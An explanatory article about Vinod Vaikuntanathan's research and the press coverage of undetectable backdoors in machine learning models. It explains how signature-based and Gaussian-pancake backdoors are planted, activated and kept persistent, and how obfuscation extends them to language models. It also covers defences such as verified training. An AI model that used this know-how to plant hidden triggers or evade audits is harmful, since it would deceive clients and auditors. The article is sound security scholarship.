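# Vinod Vaikuntanathan's talks and press coverage on cryptography and trustworthy machine learning

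## The result he is known for: backdoors that no efficient test can find

Vinod Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he holds the Ford Foundation chair in engineering. He works on lattice-based cryptography, which rests on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. He shared the 2022 Gödel Prize, an annual award for papers in theoretical computer science, for two papers on homomorphic encryption. One use of this encryption is to run demanding computations on servers that nobody has to trust, according to his department's announcement, MIT EECS's *Vaikuntanathan wins Godel prize for homomorphic encryption research*. He is also co-founder and chief cryptographer of Duality Technologies. His page at MIT's computer science laboratory,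 MIT CSAIL's *Vinod Vaikuntanathan*, lists statistics and machine learning among his recent interests.

Homomorphic encryption addresses one danger of that arrangement, that the server sees the data. In 2022 Vaikuntanathan, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim and Or Zamir published a paper on another danger, that someone who trains a machine learning model for a client can plant a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Researchers had built backdoors before, but Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, describe the field at the time as a cycle of attacks, defenses and new attacks in which neither side could guarantee anything. The 2022 paper proved that certain backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning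 every test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers already make when they design encryption.

### The bank and the startup

The standard example is a bank's loan decisions. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), the student notes from a lecture Vaikuntanathan gave at MIT on 7 April 2026, describes a bank that wants a classifier to label each application "approve" or "deny". A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. The bank gives its customer data to a startup, which trains the model and delivers it but secretly keeps a key. With that key, the startup can later take any customer's record, change it slightly, and reverse the decision.

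The formal definition uses three algorithms. Honest training takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. Backdoored training takes the same examples and returns a classifier ĥ and a secret backdoor key. Activation takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′, within a fixed small distance of x, such that ĥ(x′) ≠ ĥ(x). The distance can be the number of changed coordinates or the Euclidean distance. Activation reverses the classifier's original answer, so if that answer was wrong about a customer, the altered record gets the right decision.

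Undetectability is defined by comparing honest training with backdoored training. A referee tosses a coin to choose between them and gives a tester the result. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only feed in inputs and read outputs can guess the coin toss noticeably better than chance. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for a tester who has the full model, including its weights, and the training data. "Not noticeably better" means that as the security parameter n (a size setting, much like the length of a key) grows, the tester's advantage over chance shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power of 1/n. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about a model of one particular size.

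Another property is non-replicability, which means that someone without the key cannot produce inputs that activate the backdoor. The 2022 paper defines this by comparison because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a model misclassifies, and anyone may find one by chance. An attacker who can request activated versions of any number of records must be no better at making a new adversarial example than an attacker who has only the model. Choi and Wu give a simpler and stricter condition, that finding any adversarial example is hard for someone who has only the model. A classifier with many natural adversarial examples fails that condition whatever its trainer did.

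Clients also tend to train a delivered model further on their own data, and a backdoor is persistent if it survives this. The paper proves that a trainer can make any neural network persistent, with or without a backdoor, by running three copies of it side by side and taking a majority vote. Slightly changing any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to it, so here it leaves every weight unchanged. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a model should find this suspicious, and the theorem does not address how to hide it.

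### A signature check inside the classifier

The paper begins with a simpler backdoor based on a secret checksum. The attacker splits the input's coordinates into, say, 2,048 groups and chooses a secret bit for each. The doctored model checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is even or odd. If all 2,048 results match the secret bits, the model discards the classifier's answer and uses one designated coordinate to determine the output. If the secret bits are chosen at random, a given input passes with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. Anyone who has the bits can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who can read the model can copy the bits out of it, and someone who collects enough inputs that pass the check can work them out.

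Digital signatures repair this. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message and that anyone can check. The information needed for checking is public, so the trainer can put it inside the model and give nothing away. The trainer treats each input as three parts: w, which is most of the record; y, a single bit; and σ, a slot as long as a signature. The backdoored model then works as follows:

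- if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), output the decision that y encodes;
- otherwise, output what the original classifier h would have said.

To activate the backdoor, the startup writes the decision it wants into y, signs (w, y) with its secret key and puts the signature in the slot. It leaves the rest of the record unchanged. If the data are real numbers, the plus or minus signs of some coordinates can encode the bits.

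The backdoored model and the original differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a bank tester who found one without the key would have forged a signature. A secure signature scheme prevents any efficient algorithm from doing this, even after it has seen valid signatures on many other messages of its choosing. The bank could run ten million old applications through the model and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor doesn't affect the model's accuracy on those applications. Non-replicability follows in much the same way, since a hundred activated records provide signatures on a hundred messages but don't help anyone forge a signature on another.

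This construction works for any classifier, provided one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography already depends on that assumption. Someone who can read the model's weights could find the signature-verification circuit beside the real classifier, but could not use the backdoor, because the verification key cannot produce signatures. The paper shows how to implement signature verification for one lattice-based scheme as a four-layer neural network, which would look less out of place, but it does not prove that this would hide the backdoor.

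The April 2026 lecture compares the size of the backdoor's change to the input with the change that would suffice without a backdoor. Suppose that inputs are strings of n independent random bits (a product distribution) and that the classifier errs on 1 percent of inputs. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that almost every string is within about √n bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. The same is true for any fixed error rate above zero.

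An uncompressed color photograph of 700,000 pixels has about 16.8 million bits, or n = 2²⁴. Ignoring constants, the √n flips in Talagrand's inequality come to 4,096. The signature backdoor needs polylog(n) flips, meaning some fixed power of log n. The base-2 logarithm of n is 24, so if the power is 2, that is 576 flips. The backdoor also works on every input, while the inequality leaves out a small fraction. Choi and Wu add that the inequality may not extend to data whose bits depend on one another, as they do in a photograph. It also doesn't show which bits to flip, which the key holder can compute immediately.

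This comparison depends on the power and the input size. The theorem does not fix the power at two, and the cube of 24 is 13,824, well above √n. Even with a power of two, a loan record of 4,096 bits gives a squared logarithm of 144, while √n is 64. The saving in changed bits appears only with very large inputs. Activation never fails, which is worse for the bank than the saving in changed bits.

### Gaussian pancakes

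Someone who reads the weights would find an added circuit, so the 2022 paper hides the backdoor in random numbers that some models contain anyway.

Random Fourier features are such a model, a simple one with a single hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. For each of m features the algorithm draws a vector gᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions) and a random phase bᵢ, and computes

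φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Training determines only the output weights wᵢ, and the decision is the sign of the sum of all wᵢφᵢ(x).

The dishonest trainer changes one thing, the source of the vectors gᵢ. They pick a secret vector s, which is the backdoor key, and draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Vectors of this kind lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to s, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input:

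φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩)

≈ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + an odd multiple of π)

= −φᵢ(x).

Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum changes sign, and "deny" becomes "approve". The sum is only approximately negated because the pancakes have some thickness. With output weights scaled to total length 1, the error in the sum is at most about √m times that thickness. The theorem assumes that the trained classifier keeps its sums a certain distance from zero, and the trainer makes the pancakes thin enough to keep the error below that distance. The vector s can also be sparse. For inputs with d coordinates, it needs to change only d^ε of them, for any ε above zero that the trainer chooses.

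Choi and Wu describe the effect differently. In their version, the inner products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ lie near whole numbers, so the extra term is a multiple of 2π, the cosine does not change, and x and x + s get the same output. The lecture notes call this a semantic collision, meaning that a model gives two unrelated inputs nearly the same internal representation. The two accounts are compatible because the hardness proof allows the trainer to center the pancakes on any fractional value, with one half giving the flip and zero giving the collision. The flipping key can also produce a collision, because adding it twice shifts each inner product by nearly a whole number and restores the original output.

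The weights do not reveal the backdoor because detecting it efficiently would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which is to tell ordinary Gaussian samples from samples with a hidden striped pattern. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which cryptographers believe is impossible. If any efficient test, including one not yet invented, could separate backdoored models from honest ones, it could also be used to solve CLWE. Someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could train an output layer on top of them and apply the test to the finished model, and the result would show whether the vectors had stripes.

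It also shows that the startup needs to tamper only with the random number generator. Even if the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that the startup ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the bank could still receive a backdoored model unless it had certified the randomness too.

The lattice assumption drew concern for a few weeks in late 2026. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found new results on lattice cryptography with an internal research version of its Claude model, and that rumors about them had spread. One result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on *structured* lattices in not much more than polynomial time. These lattices have an algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026),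 a statement by a review panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by conventional computers on either kind. Other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CLWE derives its hardness from arbitrary lattices, with no special structure to exploit, so the case for the pancake backdoor is, if anything, slightly stronger than before.

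The paper sketches a variant for networks of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. This variant can push decisions in only one direction, and it relies on a separate conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs. Both white-box constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer.

The pancake backdoor existed mainly as a proof for four years. Collins and colleagues then built it in ordinary Python with two standard numerical libraries, showing that planting it takes no special tools. In their main test, inputs had 64 coordinates, the key touched 10 of them, and the model had 1,200 features. The backdoored model was right on 68.8 percent of inputs and a clean one on 68.4 percent. At first the true key flipped only 83 to 87 percent of answers, because the code used thick pancakes, in which inner products could stray a tenth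 from a half-integer. When the team tightened this to a thousandth, the rate rose to as much as 99.9 percent. Six statistical comparisons of weights and outputs found no difference from a clean model. This is limited evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because none of the six was designed to search for stripes along an unknown direction, and Collins and colleagues warn that the sizes they tried have no established cryptographic meaning.

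Unlike the signature backdoor, the pancake backdoor can be reused by anyone who sees one record before and after activation. Activation always adds the same vector, so subtracting the original record from the altered one reveals the key, which works on every other record. The 2022 paper left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

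*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient attacker can do without the key. The 2022 paper did not analyze the strength of its pancake backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues report that it is below one, meaning that an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

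The Python experiment suggests why. A random fake key flipped about 49 percent of answers, compared with 99.9 percent for the true key. Collins and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor responds to the true key alone, and the gap supports them, but a random nudge still reverses the decision about half the time. If an applicant could query the bank's model and tried ten random nudges, all ten would fail only about once in 800 attempts, assuming the tries are independent. An applicant with the true key doesn't need those queries, because it works with one fixed change that the startup can hand over in advance.

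## How the press reported the result in 2022 and 2023

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two results in its abstract. The signature backdoor works in any classifier but is proven only black-box undetectable, while the white-box undetectable backdoors are limited to simple networks. Some early coverage combined the two results, describing white-box undetectable backdoors that work in any classifier.

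Bruce Schneier posted the abstract twice on his computer security blog, Schneier on Security, with little comment. *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) contained only the abstract until the next day, when he added a link to a post by the writer Cory Doctorow. Ten months later, in *February 2023 Archives* (2023), he posted a revised abstract that named the hard problems behind the proofs. He added that securing machine learning systems "is really hard".

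Most reporters left out the consequence stated at the end of both versions of the abstract. Even if someone invented a training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that looks the same to every efficient tester but has an adversarial example for every input. An auditor therefore can't efficiently certify robustness from the finished model, because that would distinguish the two classifiers, which the proof rules out. For classifiers in general, this applies to auditors who can only query the model, but for random Fourier features it applies even to auditors who have the weights.

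### "Any machine-learning algorithm"

In Pluralistic's *Undetectable backdoors for machine learning models*, Doctorow wrote that the paper shows how to backdoor any machine learning system. As he described it, the attacker tampers with a random number generator and gets a key that can make any input produce any output, and even a buyer who inspects the data, the training procedure and the model can't detect the backdoor. None of the paper's constructions does all of this. The pancake method tampers with random numbers, but it works only for simple networks, and its key can only reverse a two-way decision. The signature method works in any classifier and lets the attacker choose the output, but a buyer who opens the model might find the backdoor.

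Doctorow warned that he was unqualified to assess the proofs. He wrote that the authors had no great ideas for mitigation, and he mentioned checking the random number generator and finishing the training oneself. He left out averaging the model's answers over randomly perturbed copies of the input, which the paper supports with a theorem. Averaging stops any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who knows the noise level and can make larger changes unnoticed.

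The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum made the same broad claim in its headline, *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*. The article survives as a repost by BINUS University. Taken literally, the headline includes chatbots and the software that steers robots, but the theorem covers only classifiers. The paper's own abstract uses the phrase "any model", so the word "any" did not originate with the reporter.

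The article's opening is less accurate. It describes a criminal who gains "unfettered access" to an algorithm and tampers with its data. The startup in the loan example has no access to the bank's computers and changes no stored records. As the article later explains, the startup knows how to alter an application so that the model approves it. Michael Kim, a co-author, gave the magazine a more careful summary. He said that the backdoors escape even detection methods that nobody has developed yet, which the theorems support if their assumptions hold, and that existing models could have backdoors but need not. He also predicted that the findings would carry over to many other settings.

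*Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), a highlight from the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) on the website of the US mathematics institutes, distinguishes the two results. It says that the signature backdoor can be planted in "any model", and that the kind that leaves a model looking identical to a clean one can be planted in "some models". IAS was writing about its own visitor, the co-author Or Zamir, so the piece is closer to an announcement than to independent reporting. It also overstates the result by calling undetectable backdoors "essentially inevitable". The paper argues that the *risk* is inevitable, because no efficient test can rule out a backdoor. Whether a particular model has one still depends on whether its trainer planted it.

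### Downloaded and fine-tuned models

In May 2022, the journalist Ben Dickson gave a fuller technical account in his TechTalks article *Machine learning has a backdoor problem*. He wrote that an engineer who looked closely at the model's architecture would notice the signature check. He also claimed that white-box backdoors threaten the open-source models people download from public repositories, and that the researchers had proved a well-made backdoor survives fine-tuning.

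The paper does not prove both claims for any single backdoor. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor is sure to stay hidden. The paper proves white-box undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer, and most downloaded models have far more. The proof of survival applies to signature backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave the question open for the pancake backdoor. The majority-vote trick would protect the pancake backdoor too, but a model made of three copies and a vote would no longer look like honestly trained random Fourier features.

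A commenter on the first Schneier on Security post asked whether a buyer could make small random changes to a delivered network and then quickly retrain it. The persistence theorem doesn't settle this, because adding noise to all the weights at once could damage all three copies of the network used in the majority vote.

The Next Web republished Dickson's article a few days later as *Machine learning has an alarming threat* (2022). The new headline is more alarming than his, but the line below it, "we don't yet know how to spot them all", is too hopeful. "Yet" suggests that better detectors will solve the problem, but no efficient detector can if the cryptographic assumptions hold.

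### Trusting a model that someone else trained

Vaikuntanathan told IEEE Spectrum that companies planning to outsource their training "should be very worried" and that the backdoors "would be easy to implement". Dataconomy (2022) had repeated the remark by 17 May. In the same article Shafi Goldwasser said that you cannot "blindly trust" a model you did not train yourself. Zamir told TechTalks that outsourcing the training and then using the network as received "can never be secure".

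The theorems don't show that third-party models fundamentally cannot be trusted, although it is easy to draw that conclusion from these remarks. They show that a model can't be trusted just because somebody examined it and found nothing. For signature backdoors, this holds only when the examiner cannot look inside the model.

A buyer who specifies the training algorithm can demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran it. The buyer must also supply the random numbers or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. More seriously, a bank that hires a startup for its expertise may have no agreed algorithm to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work. The words "blindly" in Goldwasser's statement and "as received"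 in Zamir's are therefore essential to what they said.

Training a model yourself doesn't fully protect against backdoors either. If a bank trained its own random Fourier features model with a tampered random number generator, it would end up with the same backdoored model a dishonest startup would have delivered.

Vaikuntanathan's phrase "easy to implement" is fair for the signature backdoor, which the paper describes as simple enough to be a practical attack. His warning applies best to a company that checks a finished model only by running test data through it.

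Another commenter at Schneier on Security argued that a backdoor stays unknown only while nobody uses it, because investigators can compare a user's inputs with what that user gained. For example, a bank might notice oddly similar digits in the applications of a group of borrowers who defaulted. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only tests of the model, not records of its use. The commenter also expected random inputs to trigger the backdoor sooner or later, but a random input has almost no chance of passing a signature check.

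### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

Vaikuntanathan also gave IEEE Spectrum a precedent from cryptography, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* recounts that in 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson announced that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its later output. After news reports in 2013 raised public concern, the US standards agency, NIST, advised against using the generator and announced its removal from draft guidance (NIST, 2014).

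The precedent is closest to the pancake backdoor, since in both cases the attacker tampers with a source of randomness and the result looks normal to everyone else. Vaikuntanathan said that the generator "was shown to be backdoored", which slightly simplifies the history, because Shumow and Ferguson showed only that it could have a backdoor. According to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's *Dual EC* (2015), the evidence that the US National Security Agency had set out to subvert the generator came from the documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

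Experts also had reasons to suspect Dual_EC_DRBG. Bernstein and colleagues note that it was much slower than the alternatives and produced more biased numbers. A pancake backdoor gives an efficient tester no such clues. But NIST acted on its own evaluation and the public's lack of confidence, without needing to prove that anyone held the secret number, and three other approved generators were available. A bank with doubts about a supplier could replace a model on the same grounds.

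### Quanta Magazine and "the 1950s and 1960s"

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, published on 2 March 2023, explained the two kinds of undetectable backdoor through two reasons a company might outsource training. A company without machine learning experts hands over its data, accepts whatever network comes back and tests it on new examples, so a black-box undetectable backdoor is enough to fool it. A company that has the experts but lacks the computing power specifies the network and the training method and then examines the weights, so fooling it takes a white-box undetectable backdoor. The article also reported that the white-box kind had been proven only for relatively simple models.

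The article says that no test based on inputs and outputs could ever reveal the first kind of backdoor, but the theorem covers only efficient tests. Someone with unlimited time could try possible signatures until one worked.

Researchers who study backdoors mostly rely on methods that seem to work but have no proof behind them. Vaikuntanathan said this reminded him of "the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography", when cryptographers were building working systems without a theory of what security meant. A system might have gone unbroken only because nobody had tried the right attack. Later cryptographers defined what an attacker may do and what counts as success, and then proved that any successful attacker could also solve a problem believed to be hard. In 1988, Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first digital signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security.

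Goldwasser and colleagues discuss research from before 2022 in which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built backdoors by hand and asserted that these "do not introduce artifacts". The three did not define "artifacts". Their evidence was that existing defenses had failed to find the backdoors, so a new defense could have overturned the claim.

The comparison is weaker as a prediction that machine learning security will develop as cryptography did. Cryptographers design their systems so that they can prove things about them, and Bogdanov and colleagues observe that even minor changes in implementation can destroy such a system's security. A neural network's weights, by contrast, come from training on messy data. The 2022 proof also helps the attacker, while the proof for signatures protected their users. Vaikuntanathan later moved the comparison back to the 1920s and 1930s.

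Quanta Magazine asked three outside researchers for their views. Ankur Moitra of MIT called the paper "very thought-provoking" and hoped it would be a step toward more complicated models. He and two colleagues had worked on a related construction, a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from one that generalizes well. Aleksander Mądry, also at MIT, was not surprised by the result but was glad to see a proof of intuitions that the field had "never put on solid ground". He warned that deep networks are much harder to reason about, because the effects of one layer cascade through the next.

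The article judged that the results were still mainly of theoretical interest. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Haifa, replied that in his experience most theoretical advances in cryptography eventually matter in practice. The pancake backdoor has since moved somewhat closer to practical use, with a Python version that Collins and colleagues built in 2026, but only at sizes too small to reveal much about security.

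The big open question in the article was whether the white-box method could work in modern networks, which have many layers and adjust all their weights during training. That training might wash out a pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues have now answered part of it. Their backdoor works in networks of any depth if three conditions hold:

- the first layer is random, compresses the input and stays frozen during training;
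- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Freezing the first layer avoids the washing-out problem without solving it. The key also produces semantic collisions instead of reversing decisions, so an applicant could not use it directly to turn a bank's "deny" into "approve".

Unlike the 2022 guarantee, this one holds even against testers with unlimited computing time, but it is weaker in that it may leave the tester a non-negligible advantage. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the possible advantage is about √(m/n). For a million numbers compressed to a hundred, that is around 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

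Zamir suggested to Quanta Magazine that the trainer could instead hide the signature backdoor's added code with program obfuscation, a cryptographic way of making a program unintelligible while it still works. The result might look suspicious, he said, but the trainer could plausibly deny any wrongdoing. According to the 2022 paper, the standard form of obfuscation would not be enough for white-box undetectability. Bogdanov and colleagues report that a 2024 work used obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to some neural networks and language models. It had to assume that honest models also contain obfuscated code, and the method is far from practical.

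In an editor's note, the magazine discloses that the Simons Foundation funds both it and an institute that Goldwasser directs, and says that the foundation's funding decisions do not influence coverage. Moitra, Mądry and Ishai give the article's most favorable judgments. None of them wrote the paper, though two work at Vaikuntanathan's university.

Zamir's advice to readers was milder than what he had told TechTalks the year before. He said the authors did not want people to conclude "Don't use machine learning", because a user may be able to clean a network of backdoors without finding them, much as hand sanitizer works without anyone checking whether the hands are dirty. The two statements are consistent, since his earlier warning was about networks that a client uses exactly as they arrive.

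## What he told security professionals and reporters in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 Vaikuntanathan spoke at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a yearly meeting of the computer security industry that drew more than 40,000 people. He sat on the Cryptographers' Panel, a keynote discussion that covered AI and quantum computing. He also gave an interview to Afternoon Cyber Tea, a podcast hosted by Ann Johnson of Microsoft, which published it on 6 May as *Bringing the Cyber Tea to RSA 2025* (2025). He had last attended the conference in 2019, as a co-founder of Duality, and remembered hearing a little then about backdoors in cryptographic algorithms. This time, he said, AI had "really kind of taken over".

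### The argument in the podcast

Johnson asked whether AI would help attackers or defenders. Vaikuntanathan expected it to help both groups find flaws in software, but he was more concerned about how fast companies were building AI models into their products. He said that a model, unlike a program written by people, emerges from training, rather like a brain. Anyone who looks inside a model sees numbers, and mostly can't tell from them why it gives the answers it does.

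He then turned to the 2022 paper. He said companies routinely outsource training, sometimes to very small firms. Such a firm could deliver a model that performs well on average and keep a key that changes the model's behavior. The user could inspect the architecture, the weights, "whatever they want", and still not know the backdoor was there. He added two problems that can arise even when the trainer is honest: adversarial inputs, and differences between the data a model learns from and the data it meets in use. He said nobody had satisfactory solutions to any of these problems, and he worried that "we are sort of putting the cart before the horse".

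The pancake backdoor stays hidden because finding one secret direction among many dimensions is a hard computation. The order of the argument might lead a listener to think that backdoors stay hidden because models are hard to understand, but a random Fourier features model is simple enough to write in one line, and an auditor knows what every number in it is for. Better tools for explaining models would not find the backdoor unless they also solved the hard computation.

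Johnson, who calls herself a cyber optimist, asked if he was one too. He said he was a "cautious" one. He said that for a long time people protected information with improvised methods, others broke them, and the designers patched them. In his account, this cycle ended in the 1970s with the paper in which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography. He said AI security is where cryptography was "in the 1920s or '30s". Researchers are still working out what the threats are and how to define them, and he saw little hope of solving a problem that nobody can define. He was optimistic because so many bright people and so much money had gone into the field.

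Two years earlier, he had told Quanta Magazine that the field resembled cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s. By his own dating, that comparison put the field ten or twenty years short of a proper theory, while the later one put it forty or fifty years short. He didn't explain the change, and a remark made in conversation is weak evidence.

His point about definitions is sounder, though a definition doesn't guarantee a solution. The 2022 paper defined undetectable backdoors precisely and used the definition to prove that, for some models, no efficient test can find them. Such a proof still helps auditors by showing which kinds of audit are a waste of effort.

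### Testing a model on inputs

A bank that receives a loan classifier will probably first test it on applications it kept back from the trainer. This test measures accuracy well, but it won't reveal an undetectable backdoor because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, inputs that activate one must be vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. If the classifier gets 3,000 randomly chosen applications right, the bank can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate on such applications is below 0.1 percent.

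Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help a tester detect the signature backdoor either. The theorem covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers, even if they can also query the original classifier. Detecting the backdoor in any classifier would still require forging a signature, so the guarantee needs only one-way functions.

Johnson mentioned a friend who leads Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. A red team that tests a system only by giving it inputs can find the natural failures Vaikuntanathan listed, such as adversarial inputs, but has practically no chance of finding a signature backdoor.

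### Reading the weights

The podcast's claim about architecture and weights depends on the paper's two white-box constructions, which cover only networks with one hidden layer and assume that CLWE or finding hidden cliques is hard.

Within those limits, the backdoor stays hidden even if the trainer hands over the random numbers used in training, since no efficient test can tell them from the numbers an honest trainer would use. It also defeats the spectral methods other researchers had proposed, which look for backdoors by searching for unusual directions in a model's internal data. Any such method that found this backdoor would also solve a lattice or clique problem.

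Inspectors can still catch a less careful attacker by reading the weights. They might find the signature-checking circuit, which the paper does not prove is hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues also think that a trainer who planted a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data would probably fail to make it undetectable, because spectral methods work against known attacks of that sort. Inspection is therefore useful when it finds something, but it can't rule out a backdoor.

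Vaikuntanathan said he and his colleagues had put an undetectable backdoor into "a machine learning model", which is literally true. Security professionals who were buying deep networks would have assumed he meant theirs, but the 2022 theorems don't prove a claim that broad. The paper's list of takeaways is no more precise. It includes the claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard assumptions, without mentioning how many layers the classifier has.

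A paper that Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 comes closer to what he described. They turn a trained network into a logic circuit, add a backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and turn it back into a network. Their obfuscation makes any two programs of the same size look alike if both compute exactly the same function. A backdoored network computes a slightly different function from a clean one, so the proof needs another step. The backdoor opens only if part of the input, fed through a pseudorandom generator, produces a string stored in the network. If that string were truly random, almost certainly no input would produce it, and the network would behave exactly like the clean one. No efficient test can distinguish a truly random string from a pseudorandom one, so the inspector can't tell whether the backdoor can ever open.

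This method works for deep networks and, with further assumptions about hiding messages in text, for language models. It assumes that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist. It also assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before delivery, perhaps to protect trade secrets, because otherwise the obfuscation would expose a dishonest supplier. A bank can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

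### The open question on his slides

About half a year after the podcast, Vaikuntanathan seemed to take the claim back. In his slides for *Cryptography and AI*, a lecture for a winter school on cryptography and machine learning, he marked this question "OPEN": "Are there white-box undetectable backdoors for classification models?" In a footnote, he thanked Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn for highlighting it. But the 2022 paper proves that random Fourier features, which are a classification model, can have such a backdoor.

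He gives no reason on the slide, but the likely one is that he had changed the definition. Earlier in the slides, he requires that changing the classifier's answers on demand "should be hard" without the key, a condition he calls non-triviality, or power asymmetry. The 2022 definition of undetectability has no such condition, and in the paper, non-replicability is a separate property that a backdoor may lack.

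The pancake backdoor fails the new condition because an outsider can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues credit that observation to Christ and Gunn, the two people thanked on the slide. The shared names suggest that the observation is probably linked to the open question, but this is an inference. The backdoor is also replicable, but that matters less here because the condition on the slide concerns someone who has never seen an activated record.

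On this reading, the 2022 theorem stands. It is still unknown whether a classifier can have a backdoor that is hidden from people who read the weights and also gives the key holder a power nobody else has. The obfuscated networks may not count as an answer, because they depend on honest suppliers doing something they don't normally do.

The podcast claims therefore go further than the evidence on both the range of models and the value of the key. "I'll have the key" suggests that only the trainer can control the model. But with the pancake backdoor, a bank's bigger worry would be that strangers can fool the model without any key, which the bank could discover by ordinary testing.

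### Certificates of robustness

A robustness certificate guarantees that no small change to an input will alter a model's answer. If a dishonest trainer can imitate robust classifiers undetectably, an efficient certifier must either reject practically all honest classifiers or sometimes certify a backdoored one.

Many verification tools read the weights, and the argument rules them out only if the robust algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor. Random Fourier features are not a convincing example. If an outsider can efficiently fool the backdoored model, the same method must usually fool honest models too, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The honest models were therefore not robust either, so a certifier that rejects them all makes no mistake. For certifiers that read weights, the obstacle will become serious only if someone shows that the answer to the question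 on the slide is yes.

### Checking how the model was trained

Vaikuntanathan's paper also discusses a third kind of audit, the most promising of the three, which he did not mention in the podcast. The client checks the training instead of the finished model, by requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm.

The random numbers need a separate check. The client can supply them, have several servers generate them, or ask the trainer to prove that it drew them properly. If the checks on the algorithm and the randomness both succeed, the model is one that honest training would have produced, and the trainer has had no opportunity to plant anything.

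The client has to control where the trainer's random numbers come from. Disclosing them afterwards isn't enough, because pancake vectors pass every efficient test. The client could instead choose a short seed and require the trainer to expand it with a standard generator. In the Python version that Collins and colleagues built, the tightest setting put every inner product within a thousandth of a half-integer. For a given key, an honestly drawn vector lands in that range about once in 500 tries. The model had 1,200 vectors, so the chance that honest draws would put all of them in that range is about 1 in 10³²⁰⁰. Even a trainer who could secretly try out seeds would never find one that did this.

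This protection also has gaps. A startup that collects the training data can tamper with it before the verified training begins. An honestly trained model can still have natural adversarial examples. The proofs also don't help a bank that has no agreed algorithm to check. But a bank that only needs computing power can insist on these checks before it accepts the model, so "they won't have a clue" is too pessimistic in that case.

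### "Larger than the Earth"

Vaikuntanathan also said in the podcast that a large enough quantum computer would break essentially all the public-key encryption now used on the internet, though nobody knew when or whether someone would build one. He was glad that NIST, the US standards agency, had just finished standardizing replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, were in the news on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published its quantum attack on structured lattices, which both standards use.

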